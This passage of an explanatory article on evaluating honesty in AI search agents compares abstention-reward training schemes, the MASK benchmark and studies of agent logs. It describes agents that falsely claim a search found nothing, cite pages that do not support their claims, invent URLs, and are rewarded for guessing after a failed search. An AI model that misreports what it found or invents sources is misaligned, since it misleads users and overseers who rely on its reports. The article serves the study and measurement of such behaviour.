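| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 | 58.5 | −0.31 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 15.9 | 56.1 | −0.02 |

Compared with training with no reward for abstaining, AWA-RL with γ at 0.2 produced 2.3 fewer correct answers and 15.7 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. That is a good trade-off for almost any user. It also did better than the fixed reward of 0.2, with four more correct answers per hundred and about as many wrong ones.

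Zhang and colleagues consider AWA-RL with γ at 0.2 the best version because it has the highest "reliability-aware F1". That measure, which they present as new, is the F1 that OpenAI used for SimpleQA, and it penalises wrong answers only lightly. For someone who needs to be 75% sure before acting, the fixed reward of 0.8 produced the best agent in the table and the only one with a positive score. The fixed reward scores higher than AWA-RL with γ at 0.2 when the required confidence, t, is above about 0.41, so which agent is more reliable depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised.

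Basing the reward for abstaining on a question's usual difficulty can also encourage the agent to guess after a failed search. Suppose the agent normally finds the answer to a question nine times out of ten, but this time its search returns nothing useful. The reward for abstaining is still only about 0.02, before the adjustment for the overall abstention rate, so a guess with a one in twenty chance of being right has a higher expected reward. The method teaches the agent to be cautious about hard questions, but not necessarily to recognise when a search has failed.

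The three sets contain only answerable questions, so the results do not show how the agents would handle a question with no answer. Adding unanswerable questions to the training material was an unreliable alternative. When these questions made up 30% of the material, the agent with preliminary training declined only 1.8% of the test questions, while the agent without it declined 52.2%.

### What the model believed or had found

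Accuracy and abstention rates cannot establish honesty, because they do not show what grounds the model had for each reply. Suppose two agents each find good evidence for 75 questions out of 100. Agent A answers those 75, misreads the evidence for five of them, and abstains on the other 25. Agent B correctly answers 65 of its 75 and falsely says it found no answer to the other ten. Of the remaining 25, it abstains on 15 and guesses at ten, getting five right. Both agents end up with 70 correct answers, five wrong ones and 25 abstentions, but Agent A made only five honest mistakes, while Agent B made ten claims without grounds and gave ten false accounts of its search.

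MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, avoids this problem by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it states when asked neutrally. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, reports that MASK has more than 1,500 examples in six categories. In one category, the prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. These examples don't need neutral questioning because the evaluator already knows what information the model had.

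A search agent is in much the same position once it has read a page. The log records what the agent saw, so the evaluator can compare that with the reply. Suppose the question is which Dutch player stepped off the team bus first, and the log contains no page about the bus. The answer "Virgil van Dijk" would then be unsupported. "Virgil van Dijk, according to Sky Sports" would be worse because it also misstates what the agent found, which the evaluator can check without knowing who got off first.

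Zhan and colleagues checked the logs of six research agents in this way. They broke each agent's notes and final report into single claims and compared these with the pages it had retrieved. On 100 tasks chosen because agents tended to go wrong on them, between 9.8% and 15.1% of the claims were unsupported by anything the agent had retrieved. A further 7.5% to 21.4% cited a page that did not support the claim, although another retrieved page did.

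These rates are uncertain, because the automatic checker was wrong on 4.8% of claims in one standard test and 12.7% in another. The researchers also reconstructed the logs from what each product displayed on screen, so the logs may omit pages that an agent read. An unsupported claim can also be true, because the agent may have recalled it from training. Presenting a recalled fact as a finding misleads the user about where it came from, but it is a lesser fault than making the fact up.

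Invented sources are easier to detect. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) checked the web addresses that ten systems cited and separated those that had gone out of date from those that appeared never to have existed. It reports that two deep research agents invented 10.7% of the addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for eight ordinary models with search. Gemini's agent cited about 113 addresses per query and invented 13.3% of them, or roughly 15. OpenAI's cited about 41 and invented 3.5%, below the average for the ordinary models. The higher combined rate therefore reflects one agent that cites many addresses, and is not evidence that long searches generally lead to invention.

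*ReportBench* (2025), a test based on academic surveys, also found a Gemini model citing a plausible link that did not work. Neither paper tested whether agents invent sources because a search has failed. The closest evidence is Rousseau and colleagues' experiment, in which off-topic documents made one agent give far more wrong answers. To test this directly, an evaluator could disable the search tool or have it return irrelevant pages, ask for an answer with a source, and count the cited addresses that never appeared in the log.

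A complete log records which pages the agent retrieved, but not how it interpreted them. An agent asked who scored in the 2022 match between Argentina and the Netherlands may name the scorers from their 1998 match because it misread the date. To check, an evaluator can borrow MASK's method and give the model the same saved pages several times, with a neutral question about who scored in 2022. The original answer was an honest mistake if the model names the 1998 scorers every time, and a lie if it consistently names Weghorst but had given the user a different name.
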